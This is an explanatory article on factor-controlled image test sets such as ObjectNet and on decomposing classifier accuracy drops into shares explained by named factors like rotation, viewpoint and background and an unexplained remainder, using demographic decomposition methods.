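# Factor-controlled image test sets and the accuracy loss their factors do not explain

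## What is a factor-controlled image collection, and what is it for?

A factor-controlled image collection is a set of pictures whose makers chose certain conditions in advance (such as the background or camera angle), assigned or randomised them for each picture, and recorded them. Researchers use these collections to test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. An ordinary test set gives one overall score, but a factor-controlled collection also lets a tester measure how far the score falls when, for example, chairs are shown in a washroom instead of a living room, or are photographed from above.

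### ImageNet and its scores

Developers train a classifier on a large set of labelled pictures, called the training set. A procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers then score the classifier on the test set, which contains pictures kept out of training. The score indicates how well the classifier will work in later use only if the pictures it is used on resemble the test pictures.

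The standard benchmark is ImageNet. The full collection holds about 14 million pictures, organised by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. In work on classifiers, the name usually means the smaller version used in an annual contest from 2010, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They entered the names of each class into several image search engines, in English and in translation, and collected the results. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers included it only if a convincing majority agreed. When the organisers checked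 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. Each picture has exactly one label, even if it shows other objects.

The organisers kept the labels of the contest's test images secret, so researchers mostly report results on the validation set and treat it as the test set. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which presents the widely used VGG networks, does this for most of its experiments. Two common measures are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer is the assigned label, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the assigned label is among the model's five best guesses. Under top-5 accuracy, a model can still get credit when its first guess is another object in the picture. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to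 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human, and the organisers then retired the classification event.

### What comes along with a web photograph

Web photographs are an odd sample of the world, so the winning programs' scores on them do not establish that the programs recognise objects about as well as people do. People post pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site and one of ImageNet's sources, because they want others to see them. In *ObjectNet*, the 2019 paper that introduced a large factor-controlled collection, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argue that this motive leaves many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions under-represented. The typical chair stands upright in a place where one expects a chair. Class, pose and setting tend to occur in the same combinations, which statisticians call confounding. This causes two problems. A classifier can find the right label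 partly by recognising the room, and when it fails on the rare chair in a washroom, the tester cannot tell whether the room, the angle or the light caused the failure.

Neuroscientists had criticized photograph test sets before ImageNet existed. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a deliberately crude model on Caltech101, a popular set of photographs in 102 categories. The model was a bank of filters that imitated the first stage of the visual cortex and had no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. With 30 training pictures per category, it got 67% right, as good as or better than the leading systems at the time. The researchers then rendered pictures of only two kinds of object, cars and planes, and increased the variation in position, scale and pose step by step. On this seemingly much easier task,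 the same model's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. They concluded that the photograph test was inadequate, since a model that could not handle variation had done well on it.

Modern networks also use the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, removed the objects, and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks still classified complete pictures with 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They also cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 points lower when the new background came from a random group than when it came from the object's own group. Both sets of pictures were cut and pasted in the same way, so traces of the editing are unlikely to explain the gap.

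Random assignment solves this problem. If a tester picks the room at random for every object, the room carries no information about what the object is. Random assignment also spreads things the tester never listed, such as the make of the camera or the style of the chair, about evenly over the rooms, so a difference in accuracy between kitchens and bedrooms comes from the rooms. Anything that comes with a room, such as poor light in a washroom, still counts as part of the room. Randomizing backgrounds during training also weakens the link between background and object. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with random backgrounds scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone.

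### Factors, levels and cells

In experimental design, room is a factor and kitchen is one of its levels. A cell is one combination of levels of all the factors, for example kitchen and top view. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 cells, and a test that samples a system's performance across such combinations is a factorial test. The invented accuracies below show what one might find for chairs.

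| Room | Side view | 45-degree view | Top view | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 80% | 75% | 55% | 70% |
| Kitchen | 75% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Bedroom | 75% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Washroom | 70% | 65% | 21% | 52% |
| Mean | 75% | 70% | 44% | 63% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference in accuracy between its levels, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Here, going from the side view to the top view lowers accuracy by 31 points on average (from 75% to 44%). The drop is 25 points in the living room, the kitchen and the bedroom, but 49 in the washroom. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as viewpoint and room do here. A tester who had tried the viewpoints only in the living room and the rooms only from the side would miss this interaction. They would predict 45% for a washroom chair seen from above (80, less 25 for the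 view and 10 for the room), which is 24 points higher than the actual accuracy of 21%.

Finding interactions between factors takes many images because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) rendered 2,700 objects and varied position, pose, size, lighting colour and background, first one at a time, then in pairs, then all together. With 11 values for each of the first four factors and 10 backgrounds, the full grid has 146,410 combinations per object. The paper sampled 1,000 of these at random for each object and still produced roughly 7 million images in all.

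### Photographing, rendering and labelling

The most direct way to control a factor is to photograph real objects under set conditions. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) did this in a laboratory for their NORB collection, described in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*. They put 50 toy animals, human figures, planes, trucks and cars on a turntable and photographed each toy in all 1,944 combinations of 9 camera elevations, 36 turntable angles and 6 lighting arrangements. The public release has 18 turntable angles, according to NYU's *THE NORB DATASET, V1.0*. LeCun and his co-workers painted all the toys the same bright green and rescaled the pictures so that planes could not be identified by their larger size. They wanted shape to be the only useful clue, in a benchmark where "no hidden regularity can be used".

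*Are we done with object recognition?* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2017) describes iCubWorld Transformations, a set of pictures of 200 household objects in 20 categories. The set was meant to be closer to what a robot sees at work than pictures of a green toy on a grey turntable. A person held up the objects in front of iCub, a humanoid robot, and its cameras recorded the view. Four sequences each isolate one factor: the person turned the object in the plane of the image, rotated it to show other faces, moved it nearer and farther, or carried it around the robot so that the background changed. A fifth sequence mixes all these changes, but the software recorded only the object's name and its place in the frame, so nobody can sort those pictures by the values of the factors.

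ObjectNet used the same approach outside the laboratory. Thousands of crowd workers posed and photographed household objects in their own homes, using randomly chosen rooms, rotations and viewpoints. Some confounding remains because, as Barbu and colleagues point out, people hold certain objects more often than others, some objects are awkward to rotate, and some classes have typical colours.

Computer rendering can control the factors in an image more exactly than people following instructions can. *PUG* (2023) used a video-game engine to render every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles, which took 215,040 images. If a network recognises the elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the background is the cause, because nothing else has changed. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) covers 560 ImageNet classes,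 the most of any rendered set so far, and lets the user set nine factors of camera, lighting and background independently.

Galella and colleagues fault ObjectNet for having no way to vary one factor while the others stay fixed. The criticism is fair for individual pictures, because ObjectNet's design does not pair a mug in a kitchen with the same mug, at the same angle, in a bedroom. It matters less for averages, because random assignment still allows all the kitchen pictures to be compared with all the bedroom ones. Rendered images allow clean comparisons between combinations of factors, but if a classifier does worse on rendered elephants than on photographs of elephants, some of the loss may come from the rendering.

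The cheapest option is to label the factors in existing photographs. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors, including pose, background, size and lighting, made it different. The images are real photographs, and they are the same ones used to compute standard ImageNet scores. But nobody assigned the factors to the images, so the confounding remains. For example, dog images differ from the typical dog image more often in pose and background, and less often in colour, than images of other things differ from their own typical images. Such a set records factors without controlling them, so an error rate associated with a factor may be due to the class or to something else that tends to occur with the factor.

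### Test sets that vary nothing

A tester can also try to keep everything the same. A reproduced test set is a new test set made by repeating an older set's collection procedure as exactly as possible. The first of the two that matter here was for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-10's makers had drawn its images from a larger repository, Tiny Images, and had documented how. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) explains that this made it possible to collect new images from the same source with as little change as possible.

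Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then did the same for ImageNet and called the result ImageNetV2. They took pictures that users had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, followed the documented search queries, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions. If the copy were perfect, a classifier's accuracy on the old and new sets would differ only by chance, by about one percentage point either way for their 10,000 pictures. ImageNetV2 serves as a check on the factor-controlled collections because it shows how much accuracy can change when a team has not deliberately changed any factor.

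The accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the original set minus accuracy on the new one, was 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2 for most models and 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. The obvious possible causes are the named factors, meaning those that a collection's designers chose to control or match.

If the named factors are the ones that matter, adjusting for them should remove the drop in accuracy, and the invented chairs show how to measure whether it does. Suppose that an older set of web photographs contained only side views of living-room chairs, and that the classifier scored 80% on them. On the new collection, spread evenly over the 12 cells, it scores 63%, a drop of 17 points. But it scores 80% on the new collection's own side views of living-room chairs, so the different mix of cells explains the whole drop. Now suppose that it had scored 95% on the web photographs. The drop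 would be 32 points, and comparing only side views of living-room chairs would remove just 17 of them. The other 15 must come from factors that nobody listed, such as the cameras, the chairs themselves or the way people chose the pictures. Random assignment evens out these factors between the rooms of one collection, but not between that collection and ImageNet.

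## How can an accuracy drop be divided between named factors and a remainder?

The invented chairs were an easy case because all the older photographs fell into one cell, the side view in a living room. Real test sets have pictures in many cells, in different proportions. For these sets, a method from demography divides the accuracy drop into a composition share, which arises because the new set has a different mix of cells, and a remainder, which would be left if the two sets had the same mix.

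### The formula

Call the original set 1 and the new set 2. For each cell c, w₁(c) is the share of the original set's pictures that belong to the cell, and a₁(c) is the classifier's accuracy on them. For the new set, the same quantities are w₂(c) and a₂(c). A set's overall accuracy is the average of its cell accuracies, weighted by the shares. With Σ for a sum over all cells,

A₁ = Σ w₁(c)·a₁(c) and A₂ = Σ w₂(c)·a₂(c).

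Now imagine a set that has the new set's mix of cells, but on which the classifier is as accurate within each cell as it was on the original set. Its overall accuracy is M = Σ w₂(c)·a₁(c). The drop A₁ − A₂ equals (A₁ − M) + (M − A₂), and writing out the sums gives

A₁ − A₂ = Σ [w₁(c) − w₂(c)]·a₁(c) + Σ w₂(c)·[a₁(c) − a₂(c)].

The left sum is the composition share because only the shares differ between the sets, and the right sum is the remainder because only the accuracies differ. An invented example with a single factor, pose, shows the size of each.

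| | Share of original set | Accuracy on original set | Share of new set | Accuracy on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pose | 90% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Unusual pose | 10% | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| Whole set | 100% | 77% | 100% | 35% |

The drop is 42 points. With the new mix of poses and the original accuracies, the classifier would score 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%. The composition share is therefore 77 − 62 = 15 points, and the remainder is 62 − 35 = 27 points. The change in the mix accounts for only about a third of the drop, even though the new set has far more unusual poses.

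The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955. It can be used, for example, to find how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from one being older. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working independently of her and of each other, published regression versions for wage gaps. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) trace this history and show that the two methods agree exactly when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A classifier's answers are right or wrong, and rooms and viewpoints are categories, so a tester can use Kitagawa's arithmetic and skip the regression. The arithmetic also requires only each cell's share and accuracy, not the individual pictures.

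### The split depends on the reference

The imaginary set could just as well combine the original mix of poses with the new accuracies. Accuracy on it would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 25 = 47.5%, which makes the composition share 12.5 points and the remainder 29.5. The two answers differ because accuracy is 30 points lower for unusual poses than for ordinary ones on the original set, but 25 points lower on the new one. Half of all the pictures shift from ordinary to unusual poses, so the composition share is half of whichever gap is used.

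*Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) gives both versions and a third that reports the overlap separately as an interaction. Here the third version gives 12.5 points of composition, 27 of remainder and 2.5 of interaction. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the two references, which gives 13.75 points of composition and 28.25 of remainder. These splits measure slightly different things and none is the true one, so a careful tester reports the range.

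For a factor-controlled collection, there are two reasons to include the version based on the new set's accuracies. First, the new set's makers assigned poses at random, so the 25-point difference between poses there is an effect of pose, whereas confounding with light or clutter may account for some of the 30-point difference on the original set. Second, this version needs only the mix of poses in the original set, not the accuracy for each pose there. Even if that mix is unknown, the composition share in this version cannot exceed the accuracy in the new set's best cell minus the new set's overall accuracy, which in the example is 50 − 35 = 15 points.

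If the tester also divides the composition share among several factors, the order of the steps matters. Accuracy on the chairs in the earlier table fell 17 points when the test moved from side views in living rooms to an even spread over all 12 cells. If the tester changes the viewpoints first, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the living-room average, and then to 63% when the rooms change, so viewpoint accounts for 10 points and room for 7. If the rooms change first, accuracy falls to 75%, the side-view average, and then to 63%, so room accounts for 5 points and viewpoint for 12. The split differs because the two factors interact, and the share of whichever changes last includes their joint effect.

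A common remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders of the factors. It would assign 11 points to viewpoint and 6 to room by splitting their interaction evenly, though the difficulty of a washroom chair seen from above still comes from both factors together. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute changes in a model's predictions to subgroups of the data. It notes that many earlier methods depend on assumptions about causes or the form of the shift, or give only a coarse split.

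### The same labels on both sets

To compute the split with both references, a tester needs the same factor labels on both sets of images. ObjectNet's records supply w₂(c) and a₂(c), but the original ImageNet images have no matching labels. ImageNet-X doesn't provide them, because its label for an unusual pose can't be converted into one of the 50 rotations that ObjectNet's workers had to reproduce. Without new labels for the ImageNet images, a tester can only put limits on how much of the ObjectNet drop comes from composition, as above.

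Both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 have measurements of selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who pick an image as showing its assigned class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that random errors in these measurements had made the unexplained part of the ImageNetV2 accuracy drop look larger than it was.

Labelling errors can have this effect on any factor, and it can be large. Suppose that pose explains the whole drop, and that the classifier gets 80% of ordinary poses and 50% of unusual ones right on both sets. With the mixes in the table, accuracy falls from 77% to 62%, and the change in composition accounts for all 15 points. Now suppose that the labellers confuse the two poses for a random fifth of the pictures in each set. The formula then gives a composition share of 2.5 points and a remainder of 12.5. Ordinary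 poses are so common in the original set that 18 of every 26 pictures labelled unusual show an ordinary pose. The classifier does well on those 18, so unusual poses look easier than they are, and the shift towards them seems to lower accuracy only slightly.

ObjectNet's labels describe what workers were asked to do. Barbu and colleagues found that workers could pose an object to within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation, depending on the axis, and they expect the actual rotations to be less evenly spread than the requested ones.

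A cell can also be empty in one of the sets. If the original set contained only ordinary poses, still with 80% accuracy, there would be no a₁ for unusual poses and the formula would fail. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this with a third, shared mix that gives weight only to cells present in both sets. They change the original mix to the shared one, then the original accuracies to the new ones, then the shared mix to the new one, and measure the loss at each step. In this example, the shared mix is ordinary poses alone, and the 45-point drop divides into 0, 30 and 15 points. For the sets in the table, which each contain both poses, their preferred shared mix gives 4.1, 28.8 and 9.1 points.

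This scheme counts the 15 points for the unseen pose as composition, partly by convention. Nobody knows how the classifier would have done on unusual poses in photographs like the original ones, so cameras, clutter and other differences in the new collection may have contributed to those points.

### Three things called "unexplained"

The remainder concerns the difference in accuracy between two test sets. People also say that factors leave results unexplained when a classifier gets some pictures right and others wrong within the same cell of one set. For example, it might recognise half of the mugs photographed from above in kitchens and miss the other half.

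A trained classifier with fixed settings gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, so this within-cell variation is not measurement noise like the scatter in repeated thermometer readings. If two pictures in one cell get different results, the pictures or their labels must differ in some way that the factors do not describe. ObjectNet's pictures can differ in many such ways. Barbu and colleagues did not tell workers where in the room to put the object or how cluttered the background should be, and the objects themselves, such as mugs, varied from home to home.

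The amount of variation within cells does not determine the size of the remainder. For right-or-wrong results with accuracy p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for the new set in the table. Within the two poses the variance averages 0.2125, so knowing the pose removes only about 7% of it. Pose therefore predicts poorly which new pictures the classifier will miss, but the change in the mix of poses still accounts for 30 to 36% of the drop, depending on the reference. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives an example of the opposite from poverty statistics, in which race may strongly predict whether a person is poor while a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a factor that strongly affects a classifier's accuracy explains none of the drop if both sets have the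 same mix of its levels.

Sampling error arises because a test contains only some of the pictures that its makers could have taken, and another batch would give a slightly different score. Adding pictures reduces this error. It does not reduce the variation within cells, though it makes the estimate of the remainder more precise. With 100 pictures in a cell and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy will usually fall within 10 points of the truth. ObjectNet's 4 rooms, 3 viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 cells. The 113 classes that it shares with ImageNet have about 160 pictures each, which gives about 18,000 pictures in total and 30 per cell. At an accuracy near 30%, the margin of error for a single cell is about plus or minus 16 points. Averages for a whole room or viewpoint have much smaller margins because they include thousands of pictures.

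### What can be in the remainder

Wage researchers disagree about what the unexplained part means. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, treated it as an estimate of discrimination, but it can also reflect skills that the data do not record. Fortin and colleagues list three possible sources of a wage difference between two groups, which are differences in the rules employers use to pay them, in their observed characteristics, and in their unobserved characteristics.

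For image sets, the remainder has fewer possible sources. The tester runs the same unchanged program on both sets, so there is no equivalent of different pay rules. Once the tester has equalised the named factors, any remaining accuracy drop beyond sampling error must come from other differences between the pictures, or from differences in how the two teams assigned labels and scored answers.

The remainder can therefore come from a change in the composition of a factor that nobody listed. In the example, accuracy on ordinary poses fell from 80% to 50%. Exactly this drop would occur if the classifier got 90% of brightly lit pictures and 40% of dim ones right in both sets, but 80% of the original ordinary-pose pictures were bright and only 20% of the new ones were. Adding light as a second factor would then move the whole loss on ordinary poses from the remainder to the composition share.

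Cai and colleagues deliberately created such a case with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using people's education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between people's characteristics and employment, which corresponds to the remainder. A new model trained on the West Virginia data with education included reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

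Naming more factors does not always shrink the remainder. Barbu and colleagues point out that ObjectNet's pictures are easier than ImageNet's in some respects, because the objects are mostly centred and rarely occluded. Adding position and occlusion to the named factors would probably show that they raise accuracy on ObjectNet, which would leave more of the drop unexplained. A small remainder may also be the sum of large effects that cancel out.

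A tester therefore should not assign the remainder a cause by default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains a credit model's loss of performance, and attributes any remaining gap to degradation of the model itself. That inference is sound only if the checks covered every characteristic that matters. Even a complete decomposition, as Fortin and colleagues stress, shows how much a factor contributes in an accounting sense and may reveal little about the mechanism.

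### Attribution methods in machine learning

Machine learning researchers describe the same split as one between covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs, and concept shift (or outcome shift), a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer. These terms can mislead when applied to image sets, because the result depends on what counts as the input. Dimmer light is a covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, but it falls into the remainder if the input is only the recorded room, viewpoint and rotation. Cai and colleagues' method allows for this by accepting recorded information about an example, such as ObjectNet's labels, in place of the full input, even if the model never receives that information.

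Their method also works when there are too many characteristics to sort examples into cells. They train a second program to predict from the characteristics whether an example comes from the original or the new set. Examples it cannot classify with confidence are of a kind common to both sets, and these get the most weight in the shared mix.

A tester can compare image sets without factor labels by using a network's internal features as the characteristics. Cai and colleagues did so for satellite photographs, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. For a network with standard training, most of the accuracy loss came from a change in the mix of features. They then examined a network trained to form features that look alike in both periods. Less of its loss came from the mix and more from a change in the relation between features and correct answers, and it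 did no better overall. The split therefore differed between networks even though the image sets were the same. Internal features could also replace the missing ImageNet factor labels, but the shares would describe one network's features, and a tester could not read them as effects of pose or room.

An average loss can also conceal larger losses in some subgroups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the formula above, with the original set as the reference, and then search for such subgroups. Their procedure tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount through the changed mix or through changed accuracy. If so, it tests whether a shift in a few variables accounts for the loss. They prefer yes-or-no tests to estimates of every contribution because the tests need less data and do not require a diagram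 of which variables cause which. In a factor-controlled collection, the cells can serve as the subgroups, and the tester can calculate the remainder for each one. In the pose example, it is 30 points for ordinary poses and 25 for unusual ones. The classifier lost slightly more on the poses it had seemed to handle well, which would give the tester reason to look beyond pose for something that affects all the new pictures.

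## How much of the drop on ObjectNet do rotation, viewpoint and background explain?

If the effects of object rotation, camera viewpoint and background simply add up, they account for about 25 points of the 40-to-45-point drop on ObjectNet, or perhaps 16 to 20 after a correction for chance. Interactions between the factors could raise the total, but the published averages do not show by how much. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to these three factors, which is a stronger claim than their published figures support.

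### How workers took the pictures

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for reasons such as size, safety or privacy, and another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few homes contain them. Of the 313 remaining classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet.

Workers on Mechanical Turk did the task with their phones. The software offered ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one that was in the house or asked for ten more. It offered rare objects more often than common ones, since otherwise most pictures would have shown the few things everybody owns. It described each object in one to four words. Barbu and colleagues showed workers no images of the objects, except rough sketches of forks and spoons, because they did not want workers to look for, for example, a mug like the one on the screen.

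The worker then took the object to the assigned room, which was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom. The phone showed a rectangular prism with labelled sides, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from a common position into one of 50 rotations. The worker turned the object to match and photographed it from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees, lining it up with the prism on the camera's display. Workers weren't told how to keep objects at odd angles, so some propped them up and others held them.

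The recorded rotations are approximate. Barbu and colleagues chose them by spreading 50 points evenly over a sphere, roughly 30 degrees apart, and moving some to the nearby equator or poles. With posing errors of about 20 degrees, some objects were probably closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the recorded one. Like other labelling errors, these mismatches make the effect of rotation look weaker than it is.

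Workers submitted 95,824 pictures, of which 50,000 passed the checks. There were 5,982 workers in all. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information, and 20% came from central workplaces where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. Some pictures had more than one fault. The checkers rejected only clear violations, to avoid removing pictures that are hard for people. The software had assigned rooms, viewpoints and rotations evenly, but the rejections may have skewed their distribution.

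The instructions did not control the clutter, the object's place in the room, which mug or chair the worker used, the lighting, the phone's camera or how steadily the worker held the phone.

Barbu and colleagues note that it is easy to take an unrecognisable photograph in indoor light with a cheap camera. Workers had to confirm that each picture was not too blurry, but nobody recorded how blurry or cluttered it was. *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, the announcement from MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, mentions "clutter-strewn rooms", but the paper describes many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered.

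The measured effect of rotation includes any effect of the hand holding the object, for example when a teapot is held on its side in mid-air. Similarly, the effect of a room includes the effect of its usual light.

### The size of the drop

Barbu and colleagues tested six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L. They compared accuracy only on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, which are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. The newer models did better on both sets, but the gap hardly changed.

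The MIT CSAIL announcement instead reports a fall in accuracy from as high as 97% on ImageNet to 50–55% on ObjectNet. These are evidently top-5 figures, since ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. Given a drop of 40 to 45 points, its top-1 accuracy on the same classes in ImageNet must have been about 69 to 74%.

In a question-and-answer post from December 2019, Barbu and colleagues, who designed the test, said they had expected the models to do worse than humans, but not to lose so much accuracy compared with ImageNet.

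### The case for the three factors

The paper offers three pieces of evidence, all from ResNet-152. The first breaks accuracy down by factor. To measure the effect of background, Barbu and colleagues calculated each class's accuracy in each room and sorted the rooms from best to worst. They then averaged the accuracies across classes at each rank. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. The gap between the best and worst ranks was 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and viewpoint. They argue that the sorted accuracies would be nearly equal if these factors did not affect the classifier.

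Sorting within each class makes sense because the room where a classifier is most accurate may differ between objects. A classifier that relies on context might do best on plungers in washrooms and on whisks in kitchens, and an average over all washroom pictures would hide both effects.

Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy is "mostly restored" to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. They give no figure for the restored accuracy and do not describe how they chose the conditions.

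The third piece of evidence is a fine-tuning, or retraining, experiment. ObjectNet's rules forbid training a model on its pictures, but the team made a one-time exception and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. That layer turns the network's internal features into a class.

| Pictures per class used in retraining | Accuracy on the 113 shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
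|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

For comparison, Barbu and colleagues used a study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018). *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* adapted ImageNet networks to other image collections, including sets of foods, flowers and aircraft. According to Barbu and colleagues, training on 8 pictures per class raised accuracy on those collections by about 37 points. The gain on ObjectNet was 10 points. They concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls, not because of some peculiarity of its pictures that a network could quickly learn.

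The paper's reviewers mostly accepted this argument. NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, published three reviews. Reviewer 2 considered the restored accuracy crucial because it ruled out another variable, such as lighting, as the main cause of the drop. Reviewer 3 praised the work and did not object to the explanation. NeurIPS (2019) also published a short verdict on the paper, which accepted that the tests showed ImageNet to be insufficient for training models that withstand such variation.

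Reviewer 1 objected that ObjectNet does not control occlusion or clutter, and that it adds its own biases because people had to hold some objects or put them in unnatural positions. Occlusion is unlikely to explain the drop, since so few of ObjectNet's objects are occluded. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) announced a version of the collection with controlled occlusion, and reported from preliminary experiments that models adapt easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion. Clutter and hands are more plausible causes of the drop, since they may be more common in ObjectNet than in ImageNet.

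### Adding up the gaps

The three gaps add up to 50 points, which is more than the whole drop. But each gap is the difference in accuracy between a factor's worst and best levels, whereas ObjectNet's overall accuracy is an average over all levels. Recreating the most favourable conditions would therefore raise accuracy only from the average to the best level, which is less than the full gap.

Barbu and colleagues did not publish that distance, but it can be estimated from their gaps. If the levels of a factor are evenly spaced, average accuracy is halfway between the worst and the best. Moving from the average to the best level then gains 7.5 points for background, 10 for rotation and 7.5 for viewpoint. If the effects also add up, the total is 25 points, which would take ResNet-152 from 29% to 54% and leave 15 to 20 points of the drop unexplained.

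Uneven spacing changes the result considerably. Suppose that one room is good and the other three are equally bad. Average accuracy is then three-quarters of the way down from the best room to the worst, so using only the best room gains 11.25 points. The same pattern gives 10 points for the three viewpoints and 19.6 for the 50 rotations, for a total of about 41 points, which would cover nearly the whole drop. If instead each factor has one bad level and the others are equally good, the total is only about 9 points (3.75 for background, 0.4 for rotation and 5 for viewpoint). Telling these cases apart requires the accuracy at every level, not just the size of the gaps.

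The choice of scale matters less. Kornblith and colleagues argue against adding raw percentages across tests of different difficulty, because a gain of one point means something different at 50% than at 99%. They use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so adding a fixed amount multiplies that ratio by a fixed factor. With evenly spaced levels, adding the three effects as log odds gives 56% instead of 54%, a gain of 27 points.

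The assumption that the factors do not interact is more doubtful, especially for rotation and viewpoint, because both determine which side of the object faces the camera. The bottom of a mug is visible to a level camera if the mug is tipped away from it, and to a camera above if the mug is upside down. To illustrate how far the assumption can mislead, suppose that a classifier gets 60% of pictures right when they show an object's familiar side and 20% otherwise.

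| | Side view | Top view | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright object | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Tipped object | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Mean | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Average accuracy is the same at every rotation and at every viewpoint, yet upright objects seen from the side score 20 points above the overall mean. If the older test set contained only upright objects seen from the side, rotation and viewpoint together would explain a 20-point drop that would not show up at all in separate breakdowns. ObjectNet probably has a milder form of this pattern, because it combines a wide range of rotations with all three viewpoints. Therefore, neither the 25 points nor the 41 points is an upper limit.

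However, these sums assume that every ImageNet picture shows its object in the most favourable conditions, and some ImageNet pictures show chairs in odd places or mugs from above. The composition share depends on ImageNet's actual mix, so it will usually be smaller than the gain from moving every picture to the best cell.

### Sorting turns chance into a gap

Even if the room made no difference, measured accuracy would differ among the four rooms, because each has a limited number of pictures. Sorting the rooms by accuracy within each class would put the room that happened to have the easiest pictures first and the one with the hardest last. The top room might be a kitchen with easy mugs in one class and a bedroom with easy lamps in another. Averaging the top rooms across many classes would not cancel out these chance differences, because the sorting selects for them.

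The gap expected from chance alone can be calculated from the number of pictures, though the paper does not include this calculation. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 in each of four rooms. At an accuracy of 29%, the standard deviation of a room's measured accuracy is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40), about 7 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the four rooms is 2.06 standard deviations, or about 15 points, which is as large as the published gap for background. Each viewpoint has about 53 pictures per class, and the expected gap between the best and worst of three viewpoints is about 10 points, two-thirds of the published gap.

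These figures are somewhat too high because accuracy differs between classes, and results scatter less when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. ResNet-152 scored 60 to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills but under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. If accuracy were 5% for a third of the classes, 25% for another third and 57% for the rest, the mean would still be 29%, but the false gaps would be about 12 points for background and 9 for viewpoint.

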